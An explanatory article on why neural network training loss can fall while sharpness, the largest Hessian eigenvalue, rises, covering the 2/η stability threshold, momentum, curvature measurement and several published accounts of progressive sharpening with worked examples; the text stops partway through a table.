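# Why the loss can fall while sharpness rises in neural network training

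## What sharpness is, and how it limits the step size

Sharpness is the largest curvature of the training loss at the network's current weights. It limits the step size because, where the loss curves upward too strongly, a step of ordinary length overshoots the lowest point in that direction and ends at a higher loss. Yet the loss often falls during training while sharpness rises, sometimes in one sudden step, after which sharpness partly falls back. Existing explanations cover particular networks and optimisers, and Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, still describe the mechanisms behind the rise as poorly understood.

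### Loss, gradient and step

A neural network is a function that turns an input (a picture, a piece of text) into an output. Its weights are the adjustable numbers inside that function, anywhere from a few thousand of them to many billions. The training loss is a single number for how wrong the outputs are on the training data. For each example i, a per-example loss ℓ compares the network's output f(xᵢ; w) with the correct answer yᵢ, and the training loss is the average over all n examples:

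L(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Most of the experiments use squared error or cross-entropy for ℓ. Squared error is half the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, so it approaches zero as that probability approaches one.

The gradient ∇L(w) is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way:

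w_new = w − η ∇L(w)

The factor η is the step size, also called the learning rate. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient from every training example before each step. Mini-batch descent, usually called stochastic gradient descent or SGD, computes it from a small random sample, so each step takes less computation but is noisier. Almost everyone trains with mini-batches. The theory starts with full-batch descent because it always follows the same path from the same starting weights.

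### Curvature

The Hessian matrix H holds the second derivatives of the loss. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. Because H is symmetric, it has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors. A move along one eigenvector changes the slope in that direction but not along the others. The rate of that change is the direction's eigenvalue, or curvature. The loss bends upward along directions with positive curvature, downward along those with negative curvature, and runs straight along those with zero curvature.

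Sharpness S(w) is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and the trace is the sum of all its eigenvalues. The two can rank losses differently. A loss with one direction of curvature 100 and the rest flat has sharpness 100 and trace 100, while a loss with ten thousand directions of curvature 0.1 has sharpness 0.1 and trace 1,000. Some papers also call the trace sharpness. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) note in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that the word has been used loosely. They use it only for the largest eigenvalue and don't claim that this value predicts how well a network does on new data.

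### Where 2/η comes from

Take the simplest curved loss, L(x) = ½ax², with one weight x and constant curvature a > 0. The minimum lies at x = 0, so x is also the error. The slope at x is ax, and one step of gradient descent gives

x_new = x − η·ax = (1 − ηa)·x

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηa. When ηa is below 1, the weight approaches the minimum from one side. When ηa is between 1 and 2, the multiplier is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so the weight crosses the minimum at every step and lands closer each time. When ηa is above 2, the multiplier is below −1, so the weight still crosses the minimum but lands farther away each time. The boundary, a = 2/η, is called the stability threshold.

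With many weights and a quadratic loss, the same sum applies to each eigenvector on its own. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two directions of curvature 20 and 1. If the weights start at distance 1 from the minimum in both directions, the loss is 10.5, and ten steps give the following:

| Step size η | Threshold 2/η | Multiplier, curvature 20 | Multiplier, curvature 1 | Loss after ten steps |
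|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 22.2 | −0.8 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 0.11 | 18.2 | −1.2 | 0.89 | 383 |

The larger step reduces the error slightly faster in the gentle direction but makes it grow in the steep one. Since every direction shares the same η, the steepest one limits the step size for all of them, which slows progress in the gentle directions. At η = 0.09, the error along the direction with curvature 1 halves in about eight steps. If the steep curvature were 2,000 instead of 20, the step size would have to stay below 0.001, and the same halving would take roughly 700 steps.

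An unstable step size may not raise the loss right away. Suppose that in the η = 0.11 run the weights start only 0.001 away from the minimum in the steep direction and 1 away in the gentle one. The error in the steep direction, where the curvature is 20, grows by a fifth at every step. But it starts so small that progress in the gentle direction keeps the loss falling for seventeen steps before it begins to rise.

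The 2/η threshold can also be derived without eigenvectors. On a quadratic, a gradient descent step of size η changes the loss by at most −η(1 − ηS/2)·|∇L|², where S is the sharpness. When S is below 2/η, this bound is negative, so the step is guaranteed to lower the loss. Above 2/η, the step may still lower the loss if the gradient points mostly along directions of low curvature, but this is no longer guaranteed.

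When the curvature a is negative, the multiplier is 1 + η|a|, which exceeds 1 for every positive step size η. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a smaller step slows this growth but never prevents it. The growth lowers the loss because it is movement downhill, off the ridge. Divergence in a quadratic model can therefore mean either overshooting, which raises the loss, or this downhill movement.

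A quadratic matches the loss of a neural network only near the current weights, so for plain full-batch descent the sharpness limit of 2/η is exact for the quadratic model and a prediction for the real network. The limits for other optimisers involve different measures of curvature. For mini-batch training, the relevant measure is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient (batch sharpness). For optimisers such as Adam, it is the curvature after the optimiser has rescaled each weight (preconditioned sharpness).

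Momentum moves the limit in a way that a few lines of algebra can show. An optimiser with momentum keeps a velocity v, the previous step, and adds a fraction β of it to the next one. At the edge of stability on a quadratic, the error flips sign at every step without growing or shrinking, so that the next position is −x and the velocity is v = x − (−x) = 2x. The next step must be −2x. Polyak momentum takes the gradient at the current position, so its step is 2βx − ηax. Setting that equal to −2x gives

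a = (2 + 2β)/η

Nesterov momentum takes the gradient at the point to which the velocity alone would carry the weights, x + βv = (1 + 2β)x. Its step is 2βx − ηa(1 + 2β)x, and the boundary becomes

a = (1/η) · (2 + 2β)/(1 + 2β)

With η = 0.01, plain gradient descent is stable up to a sharpness of 200. Polyak momentum with β = 0.9 raises this limit to 380, because the previous step opposes the new one and shortens each jump. Nesterov momentum with the same β lowers the limit to about 136, because it evaluates the gradient farther from the minimum, where the slope is larger. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2021 that both momentum methods diverge on a quadratic whose sharpness exceeds these limits.

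### Why the height of the loss does not fix its curvature

Two points on a neural network's loss surface can have the same height and slope but very different curvatures, even at the minimum. For example, a network with two weights, u and v, might output u·v times its input and have a single training example with input 1 and correct answer 1. Under squared error the loss is ½(uv − 1)², which is zero wherever uv = 1. The sharpness at such a point is u² + v², which is 2 at u = v = 1, about 9.1 at u = 3, v = ⅓, and about 100 at u = 10, v = 0.1. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 has a sharpness threshold of 20, so it would be unstable at the last of these points.

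Yoo and colleagues proved a more general version for a two-layer linear network with many inputs and many examples. They bound the sharpness at any zero-loss solution from below and above in terms of the data and the size of the second-layer weight. Two solutions with zero loss can have very different sharpness if they split the weight sizes differently between the layers.

### The two parts of the Hessian

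What does fix the curvature is easier to see after splitting the Hessian in two. The loss depends on the weights through the network's outputs, so the chain rule produces one part from the curvature of ℓ and another from the curvature of the network itself. For a network with a single output the contribution of one example is

ℓ″ · (∇f)(∇f)ᵀ + ℓ′ · ∇²f

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output, which lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. The part containing it, called the Gauss-Newton part, never produces negative curvature when ℓ is convex, as squared error and cross-entropy are. The other part, called the residual part, multiplies ℓ′, which measures the remaining error on the example, by the curvature of the network's output. It can produce positive or negative curvature, and it disappears when the network fits its data exactly. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected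 Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, call it the nonlinear modelling error.

In the two-weight network at u = v = 0.1, the output barely responds to the weights, so the Gauss-Newton part has a top curvature of only 0.02. The error is large, so the residual part contributes curvatures of +0.99 and −0.99, and the sharpness of 0.99 comes entirely from this part. At u = v = 1, the residual part is zero and the top curvature of the Gauss-Newton part has grown to 2. The loss has fallen from 0.49 to 0, while the sharpness has risen from 0.99 to 2.

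In larger networks, the Gauss-Newton part usually accounts for the sharpness for most of training. When Cohen and colleagues compared the top eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton part with that of the full Hessian in two image-classification runs, the curves were nearly the same. *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (2023) cites many similar measurements and builds its theory on the assumption that the first eigenvalue determines the second. This assumption is well supported by experiments but not proved, and the two-weight example gives reason to distrust it when the weights are small, the errors are large and the responses are weak.

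The response factor (∇f)(∇f)ᵀ grows as a network learns, and Cohen and colleagues have seen it increase continually through training. The growth is related to changes in the network's features, the intermediate quantities it computes from its input. If the features stayed fixed and training only reweighted them, the network would behave like a linear model and ∇f would never change. When training reshapes the features, ∇f changes with them, and *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reviews a series of studies that treat rising curvature as a sign of this change. These studies establish that curvature rises as the features change, but which features raise it, and why learning them raises it rather than lowers it, depends on the network.

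The factor ℓ″ can offset this growth. For squared error it is always 1, so the Gauss-Newton part follows the response. For two-class cross-entropy it equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. As a network grows confident, its sharpness can therefore fall late in training even while its outputs respond more and more strongly to changes in the weights. Cohen and colleagues saw this in a network that learned to tell aeroplanes from cars.

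The residual part still matters when it is small, because it contains ∇²f, the rate at which the response ∇f changes as the weights move. Dauphin and colleagues showed this by penalizing the size of the gradient, which brings the Hessian into every update. They trained the same image classifier with GELU, a smooth activation function, and with ReLU, which has a kink and whose second derivative software treats as zero. Without the penalty, both versions reached 76.8% on the ImageNet test. As the penalty grew, the GELU networks improved and the ReLU networks got worse.

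### Measuring curvature without the matrix

A network with p weights has a Hessian H with p² entries. For ten million weights that is 10¹⁴ numbers, or some 400 terabytes at ordinary precision, so nobody builds the full matrix. Instead, one can compute its product Hv with any chosen vector v by taking the gradient, forming its dot product with v, and differentiating the resulting number with respect to the weights. According to *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), this takes as much computation as one ordinary gradient.

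Power iteration uses these products to estimate the top eigenvalue. It starts from a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies by H and rescales the result to length 1. Each multiplication scales the component along every eigenvector by that eigenvector's curvature, so the component with the largest curvature comes to dominate. With curvatures 20 and 1, the smaller-curvature component shrinks twentyfold relative to the other in each round, but with curvatures 20 and 19 it shrinks by only 5%, so convergence is slow. Power iteration also finds the eigenvalue of largest absolute value, so it can return a large negative eigenvalue instead of the top one. The Lanczos method uses the same products but keeps the whole sequence of vectors and estimates the eigenvalue from their best combination, which usually takes fewer rounds. To estimate the Hessian trace, Hutchinson's method averages vᵀHv over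 several vectors v of random +1s and −1s. The contributions of the off-diagonal entries cancel on average, leaving the sum of the diagonal entries.

These methods are hard to use on large models. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) note that the solvers can need hundreds of iterations and sometimes fail to converge, and that the fast attention code in modern language models often doesn't support second derivatives. Most sharpness studies have therefore used models with around ten million weights.

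Their substitute is critical sharpness, which is 2 divided by the smallest step size at which a step in the direction of the actual update would raise the loss. Finding that step size by trial takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. On a quadratic, critical sharpness equals the directional sharpness, which for gradient descent is an average of all the curvatures weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each. It can never exceed the sharpness and may be far below it. In the example with curvatures 20 and 1, it is 19.95 when the weights are at distance 1 from the minimum in both directions. When the distance is 0.01 in the steep direction and still 1 in the other, it is 1.7, although the Hessian is the same everywhere.

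Kalra and colleagues trained small image classifiers and plotted all three measures for the same runs. With full-batch training, sharpness climbed steadily from early on, while directional and critical sharpness stayed almost constant and then jumped to 2/η. The jump came from the gradient turning towards the steep direction. A plot of critical sharpness alone would show this jump but miss the steady rise in sharpness.

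Measured sharpness also depends on the data used to compute it. In some of their 2021 experiments, Cohen and colleagues trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images but computed the sharpness on only 5,000 of them to save time. A subset tends to overstate the top eigenvalue, because the directions of high curvature differ between examples and averaging over more examples evens them out. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), the largest eigenvalue for a language model with 70 million weights rose as the sample shrank from 1% of the training data to 0.1% and then 0.01%. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) uses held-out text instead, with the same batches for every model. This makes comparisons between finished models fair, but it doesn't measure the curvature that the optimiser encountered during training.

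The sharpness curve also depends on how often and at which points sharpness is measured. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026), the loss is plotted at every step but the sharpness only every 25 steps, so a spike and recovery within that gap would show up only in the loss curve. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, usually compute curvature at midpoints between successive positions of the weights, which gives cleaner curves. For networks with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations, the choice of point can change the conclusion. In some runs with very small steps in the 2021 experiments, sharpness levelled off below 2/η at the positions themselves but just above it between them.

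To smooth loss curves, the 2024 work averages neighbouring steps under a bell-shaped window, and for some plots the researchers chose the window's width by eye. A wide window hides brief increases in the loss. It also spreads a sudden drop over the steps on both sides, so the drop seems to begin earlier than it did. Smoothed curves therefore can't reliably show which of two nearby events came first.

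A falling loss curve and a rising sharpness curve don't show by themselves what caused either change. The loss may have fallen because the weights moved along directions of low curvature, because the network learned a new feature, or because an oscillation died away. The sharpness may have risen because the outputs became more sensitive to the weights, because the network's confidence changed, or only because the plot began to measure something different. If the rise then stopped or reversed, the network may have fit the data well, leaving little gradient to move the weights, or the sharpness may have reached the limit set by the step size.

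## A small network trained with very small steps

When every step is short enough for gradient descent to stay stable, overshooting can't explain a rise in sharpness. The rise has to come from the network, the data or the loss function. Cohen and colleagues examined this case in 2021 using a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each and tanh, a smooth activation function that levels off at −1 and 1. They trained it on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using squared error with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

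The step size was 2/600, or about 0.0033, which puts the stability threshold at 600. Training ran until the network classified 99% of the images correctly. Sharpness dipped briefly at the start, then rose continually until the end without reaching 600. Cohen and colleagues called this rise progressive sharpening. Stanisław Jastrzębski and co-authors had conjectured in 2020 that sharpness rises for as long as training is stable, but they worked with mini-batches, where sampling noise made the conjecture hard to confirm.

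The same experiments show that the rise doesn't depend on the choice of step size. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size η, so 100 steps of size 0.01 and 50 steps of size 0.02 both cover a training time of 1. When plotted against training time, the sharpness curves of runs with different step sizes coincided until each run reached its own threshold. Until then, all the runs were following gradient flow, the path training would take with infinitely small steps, so the size of their steps did not cause the rise.

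Cohen and colleagues also computed gradient flow directly, with a Runge-Kutta method that evaluates the gradient at four points per step to stay close to the true curve. For VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, with batch normalisation and the full CIFAR-10 training set, sharpness rose along this path from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay stable all the way, ordinary gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009 and about 16,600 steps to reach 99% accuracy. With a step size of 0.16, it reached that accuracy in 329 steps, although sharpness then meets the threshold of 12.5 early and training becomes uneven. For a deep linear network and a small Transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, gradient descent departed from gradient flow before sharpness reached the threshold.

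### The condition for sharpness to rise

Progressive sharpening has an exact condition. Along gradient flow the weights move in the direction −∇L, so the chain rule gives the rates at which the loss and the sharpness change with training time t:

dL/dt = −|∇L|²

dS/dt = −∇S · ∇L

With very small steps, the loss can only fall. The sharpness S rises when the downhill direction −∇L has a positive inner product with ∇S, the direction in which sharpness grows fastest. Because sharpness comes from the Hessian, which contains second derivatives of the loss, ∇S depends on third derivatives. These are zero on a quadratic, so its sharpness never changes. A quadratic model can therefore describe how sharpness limits the step size, but not how sharpness rises toward that limit during training.

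In the two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)², the inner product can change sign during one run. If both weights start at 0.1, gradient flow keeps them equal. While uv is below ½, the sharpness equals the remaining error, 1 − uv, so it falls to 0.5. After that it equals 3uv − 1 and rises toward 2. As uv approaches 1, the gradient goes to zero, so the weights and the sharpness level off.

### Where the rise is strong and where it is weak

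The size of the rise varies a great deal, and an explanation should account for that too. Cohen and colleagues measured the rise under gradient flow, where instability can't interfere. Using five random starts per setting, they found that sharpness rose more in networks with four hidden layers than in networks with one, and more when the training set was larger. When the network was shallow or the task easy, sharpness sometimes rose only a little, and in those cases a step size that stays stable throughout training may be practical.

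Width has the opposite effect. Cohen and colleagues trained networks with 32 to 1,024 units per layer under cross-entropy, and the wider ones sharpened less. Theory predicts this for one common way of scaling the weights, because the Hessian's change during training goes to zero as the width goes to infinity. The highest sharpness divided by the starting sharpness should then approach 1. Yoo and colleagues repeated the comparison with squared error and found that the trend may not hold.

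In a few networks, sharpness mostly fell. Networks that combined batch normalisation with squared error sometimes started with very high sharpness, which then dropped steeply. In one convolutional network, sharpness never returned to its initial value.

### The growing output layer

Li, Wang and Li (2022), in *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory*, trace the rise in sharpness to the size of the last layer's weights. The network is f(x) = A · h(x), where h(x) is the list of features the earlier layers compute and A is the vector of output weights. A small change in an earlier weight changes h, and the output changes by A times the change in h. The Gauss-Newton part of the curvature depends on the square of this output change, so it grows roughly with |A|².

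Why A should grow is clear from its own equation. With squared error and n examples, gradient flow gives

d|A|²/dt = −(4/n) · Σ (output − target) · output

If an output is 0.3 and its target is 1, the product of the error and the output is −0.7 × 0.3 = −0.21, and the example pushes |A|² up. If the output overshoots to 1.2, the product is +0.24 and the example pushes |A|² down. Training normally starts with outputs near zero, and while they remain too small, the output layer grows and the sharpness grows with it.

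Li and colleagues tracked both quantities in a two-layer linear network, deeper fully connected networks and ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. Most of the time the two rose and fell together. Li and colleagues also proved that in a very wide two-layer linear network, sharpness rises at every step until the loss is small or the sharpness passes half the stability threshold. The curvature in such a network is proportional to |A|²/m plus a constant, where m is the width. The equation above adds about the same amount to |A|² at any width, so the curvature grows less in wider networks. An increase of 10 in |A|² raises |A|²/m by 0.1 at width 100 and by 0.001 at width 10,000. This agrees with the weak sharpening that Cohen and colleagues measured in wide networks, but it also means that the proof covers the networks where the effect is smallest.

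Li and colleagues acknowledge a second weakness in the account. Over long stretches, |A|² can keep growing after sharpness has levelled off, so the other layers must play some role. The account also treats everything below the last layer as one block, so it doesn't predict how sharpening should change with depth.

### Large features that pull both ways

Growth in the output layer magnifies the response to every feature, but some features matter far more than others. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2024), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, looked for the training examples responsible for the highest curvature. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, recorded each image's loss, and picked the images whose loss had risen or fallen most in the last step. They sorted these images into groups by eye.

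The groups came in opposing pairs. Many photographs of planes have a bright blue sky, and so do some photographs of birds and ships. Early in training, the network has no features fine enough to distinguish a bird from a plane, but it can detect blue. Predicting "plane" for blue images lowers the loss on the planes and raises it on the other images with a blue sky. Training settles on a compromise between the two groups, and a small change in how the network uses blue then greatly increases the loss on one of them. Later layers amplify useful signals, and they amplify this sensitivity too.

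To test the idea, Rosenfeld and Risteski fed the network a plain block of sky colour during training. The network's internal response to the block grew quickly at first, as did the probability it gave to "plane". In a version of VGG trained with very small steps, the response to such features kept growing throughout training. With larger steps, the response slowly shrank after training reached the stability threshold.

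Rosenfeld and Risteski also proved a version of this effect for a two-layer linear network, f = c(b · x + b′ · x′). The network needs the ordinary features x to fit a target β · x. The input x′ is zero except on a few outliers, where it is large and pulls equally hard in both directions, so the best solution ignores it by setting b′ to zero. If α measures the size of the outlier signal, the curvature along b′ is c²α. Sharpness starts between α and 3α and first falls as the network stops using x′. Then c has to grow from 1 towards √|β| to fit the ordinary features. This makes the loss more sensitive to small changes in b′, even though the network no longer uses x′, and sharpness climbs to at least ⅝|β|α.

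Unlike the output-layer account, this derivation yields the early dip as well as the rise. The evidence from real networks is weaker. Rosenfeld and Risteski don't formally define an outlier or give a complete explanation. When they trained a small network on evenly spaced points from a smooth curve, data with no outliers in the usual sense, they still found two opposing groups, which were neighbouring intervals of the input. If opposing groups turn up in any data set, finding them is little evidence of what caused the rise. Yoo and colleagues add that the account doesn't quantify how much sharpening a given data set should produce.

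Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*, reduced the picture to three weights. The input has a large irrelevant feature with variance λ₁ of at least 100 and a small relevant one with variance λ₂ of at most 1/λ₁. With an output weight a and input weights b₁ and b₂, the loss is

L = ½λ₁(a·b₁)² + ½λ₂(a·b₂ − 1)²

Suppose λ₁ = 100 and λ₂ = 0.01, and training starts with b₁ = 0 and a = b₂ = 0.3. The irrelevant feature already has no effect on the network's output, and the sharpness is λ₁a² = 9. Gradient flow then raises a and b₂ together until both equal 1. The loss falls from 0.004 to zero as the network fits the relevant feature, but the larger a increases the curvature due to the irrelevant feature, so the sharpness rises to 100.

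Liu and colleagues' theorems about this model concern gradient descent with large steps, so they don't settle the small-step case. The theorems require starting weights from a restricted set and a cap on b₁ at each update. Before the run nears the threshold, they bound the sharpness between 1.1/η and 1.7/η, so this part of the proof covers a rise of at most 55%. The gradient-flow calculation above needs none of these conditions, but it describes only three weights.

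### Data that are hard to fit

Yoo and colleagues use a deep linear network with one neuron per layer to predict, from a real data set, how sharp the trained network will be. None of the models above does this. Their key quantity is the data set's difficulty, Q. For data that a linear model can fit exactly, Q is the squared length of the shortest weight vector that does so. Q usually grows with the number of images, because each image adds a constraint.

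The formula for the final sharpness follows in a few steps. In a network of depth D, the input weights and the D − 1 later weights multiply together to form the linear model, whose length must be √Q. If training starts with layers of equal size, gradient flow keeps them equal, so each has size Q^(1/2D). The output's response to the first layer is the product of the other D − 1 sizes. Squaring that product gives Q^((D−1)/D), and the sharpness is approximately

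S ≈ (σ₁²/N) · Q^((D−1)/D)

where N is the number of images and σ₁ is the largest singular value of the data matrix, a measure of how far the images vary along their strongest common direction. The exact bounds include a second term, which is tiny for these images. In the two-weight network, where Q is 1, the two terms are equal and add up to the sharpness of 2 found above.

The formula gives the following predictions for random sets of cat and dog photographs from CIFAR-10:

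| | 100 images | 300 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty Q | 0.22 | 1.70 | 44.4 |
| Predicted sharpness, depth 2 | 365 | 1,017 | 5,243 |
| Predicted sharpness, depth 3 | 283 | 1,111 | 9,876 |
| Predicted sharpness, depth 5 | 231 | 1,193 | 16,391 |

The factor σ₁²/N is close to 780 in every column, so the effect of data-set size comes almost entirely from Q. Depth multiplies this effect only when Q is above 1. With 100 images, deeper networks should end up less sharp, and Yoo and colleagues saw this reversal in ordinary networks as well. The reversal is the most convincing part of their case, because the earlier measurements, all on larger data sets, did not show it.

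Yoo and colleagues then trained wider networks, including some with tanh units, on 50 random data sets per setting and compared the final sharpness with the formula. The correlation was 0.99 for a five-layer linear network of width 2,048 and 0.81 for a four-layer tanh network of width 1,024 on photographs of house numbers. The formula seems to rank data sets well, but its values didn't match the measured sharpness, which is unsurprising because it was derived for networks with one neuron per layer.

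The same model partly explains how mini-batches affect sharpness. With two layers, the final sharpness usually falls as the input layer grows relative to the output weight. Gradient flow leaves this imbalance between the layers unchanged, full-batch descent increases it slightly, and mini-batch descent increases it further by an amount proportional to η²(N − B)/(B(N − 1)), where N is the number of training examples and B is the batch size. For 1,000 images, the batch-dependent factor is 0.009 at a batch size of 100 and 0.099 at a batch size of 10. Smaller batches and larger steps should therefore lead to lower sharpness. Yoo and colleagues saw this in their runs, but they proved it only for a single update, not for the end of training.

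### Ten optimisers on one curve

All of these accounts place the cause in the network and its data. If they are right, the choice of optimiser should make no difference until sharpness nears the threshold. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, tested this with ten optimisers on CIFAR-10. These were plain SGD, two versions each of Polyak and Nesterov momentum, and five less common optimisers that combine present and past gradients in other ways. The batch size was 4,096, large enough for training to resemble full-batch descent. Every run of a given network started from the same weights and lasted 200,000 steps, and step sizes ranged from one ten-millionth up to the point where training broke down.

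To compare optimisers fairly, Lee and Lee multiply the step size by the optimiser's total gain, which is the sum of the weights that one gradient receives over all later updates. With Polyak momentum of 0.9 this is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. They call the product h the effective learning rate. When they plotted final loss and final sharpness against h, the curves of all ten optimisers lay almost on top of one another over most of the range. For a small tanh network trained with plain SGD, the sweep divides into three regimes:

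| Effective step size h | Final sharpness as h increases | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.00005 | Falls below its starting value | Falls only slightly |
| 0.00005 to 0.003 | Rises | Falls fast |
| Above 0.003 | Falls in proportion to 1/h | Depends on the optimiser |

The lower boundary was the same for all ten optimisers. In 200,000 steps, a run with h = 0.00005 covers a training time of 10, while a run with h = 0.003 covers 600. Lee and Lee found that the sharpness curves of the slower runs coincide when plotted against training time. The two lower regimes therefore differ mostly in how far the runs had got along the same path when they stopped. The slowest runs ended during the opening dip, while the others reached the stretch where the loss drops quickly and sharpness climbs.

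The loss thus drops rapidly in the same part of the path where sharpness rises. This is what one would expect if the network lowers its loss by amplifying useful signals and becomes more sensitive as a result, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Progressive sharpening doesn't appear in the runs with the largest steps, where the stability limit is below the starting sharpness.

The upper boundary depended on the optimiser, ranging seventyfold from h = 0.0007 for one of the unusual optimisers to 0.05 for Polyak momentum of 0.9. But dividing each optimiser's stability limit by its boundary value of h gives a sharpness between about 540 and 900 in all ten cases. This scatter is not surprising, because the tested step sizes are 40 to 70% apart. So the optimisers left the common curve at about the same sharpness.

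Lee and Lee present this as the mechanism of progressive sharpening and call the common curve a "material property" of the problem. Cohen and colleagues, in the 2025 version of their work on central flows, mention that others describe the same tendency as a narrowing valley or as a landscape in which lower loss is sharper, but state that progressive sharpening "remains theoretically unexplained". Lee and Lee's evidence doesn't change that. Their experiment makes it very unlikely that an optimiser's memory of past gradients causes the rise, and it extends the 2021 result on step sizes to a much broader family of methods, but it doesn't show which property of a network or data set bends the curve upward. In their appendix, they write the rate of sharpening as the inner product of two gradients, which gives the condition for a rise but doesn't explain it.

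The sweep also covers only one data set, one batch size and three small networks, each with its own curve, and it excludes optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight separately. A full explanation would let someone predict the curve from the network and the data before training. The formula of Yoo and colleagues comes nearest, but it predicts only the end point, up to a constant factor. Nobody has derived the 350-fold rise in the VGG network from its architecture and images.

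### The fall at the end of training under cross-entropy

With squared error, the small tanh network's sharpness rose until training ended. Cohen and colleagues repeated the run with cross-entropy, again with steps small enough to remain stable, and sharpness rose for most of training, then dropped near the end without any oscillation. The drop comes from the factor ℓ″, which for two classes is p(1 − p) and shrinks as the predicted probability p approaches 0 or 1.

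Squared error penalises an output for going past its target, so outputs stop there. Cross-entropy has no such target, so once the network classifies an example correctly, it can still lower the loss by widening the margin (how far the score lies on the correct side of the class boundary). The easiest way to do this for all the examples at once is to scale up the last layer.

A simple case shows why this first raises the sharpness and then lowers it. Suppose that training changes only the scale c of the last layer and that one correctly classified example has a margin equal to c. The response of the output to the earlier weights grows in proportion to c, so their contribution to the curvature is proportional to c² · p(1 − p):

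| Margin c | Probability p | Loss | p(1 − p) | c² · p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.087 | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

The loss falls in every row. The curvature rises until the probability reaches about 0.92, then falls. At large margins the factor p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, faster than c² grows.

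In a full network the examples reach this point at different times, so the sharpness starts to fall only when enough of them have confident predictions. With ten classes, a matrix replaces p(1 − p), and all its entries approach zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. Cohen and colleagues tracked ten images through a ten-class run on CIFAR-10. At the end of training, the images' margins widened and their p(1 − p) values shrank. The sharpness dropped, while the top eigenvalue of the response matrix, which leaves out ℓ″, kept rising.

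## A plateau that ends in a sudden drop

In the runs above, loss and sharpness mostly changed gradually. In other runs, the loss stays almost constant for a long stretch, called a plateau, and then most of it disappears in a short time. This happens in the two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)² when both weights start equal and very small, and a short calculation gives the whole course of training.

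Let z be the product uv, which is the network's output. Gradient flow keeps u and v equal, so

dz/dt = 2z(1 − z)

While z is tiny, it grows by the same percentage in every unit of time. Growing from 0.000001 to 0.00001 multiplies the output by ten but leaves the loss, ½(1 − z)², practically unchanged. The same growth rate becomes visible only when z reaches a few hundredths, and it slows again as z approaches 1. Starting from u = v = 0.001, the run goes as follows:

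| Training time | Output z | Loss | Curvature along the line u = v | Curvature across the line | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.500 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.490 | −0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5.8 | 0.1 | 0.405 | −0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8.0 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 1.70 | 0.10 | 1.70 |
| 9.2 | 0.99 | 0.00005 | 1.97 | 0.01 | 1.97 |

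The curvature is 3z − 1 along the line and 1 − z across it. At the origin the slope is zero and the curvature is −1 along the line and 1 across it, so the origin is a saddle. The weights start near it and leave along the direction of negative curvature. Starting with weights ten times smaller makes the plateau last 2.3 units longer, but z takes 2.2 units to go from 0.1 to 0.9 however small the starting weights are.

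Sharpness dips to 0.5 and then climbs to 2, as it does from a start of 0.1. The loss falls fastest at z = ⅓, where the sharpness is 0.67 and still falling. Sharpness starts to rise only after three quarters of the loss has gone, and it never comes back down. With a step size below 1, the stability threshold is above 2, so overshooting plays no part. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that no minimum of this loss has a sharpness below 2.

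### Features learned one at a time

With more than one thing to learn, the loss can drop several times, and sharpness need not rise each time. Take a two-layer linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. It computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are 2×2 matrices of weights. Suppose that the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and of variance 1, and that the correct answer is 3 times the first input and 1 times the second. If both matrices start diagonal, equal and tiny, gradient flow keeps them diagonal and equal. The problem then splits into two copies of the two-weight network, with outputs z₁ and z₂:

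dz₁/dt = 2z₁(3 − z₁)

dz₂/dt = 2z₂(1 − z₂)

If both start at 0.000001, z₁ reaches half its target at time 2.5 and z₂ at time 6.9. The loss falls from 5 to 0.5, waits, and then falls to 0. The Hessian has eight eigenvalues, one for each weight:

| Stage | Loss | Eigenvalues | Sharpness | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
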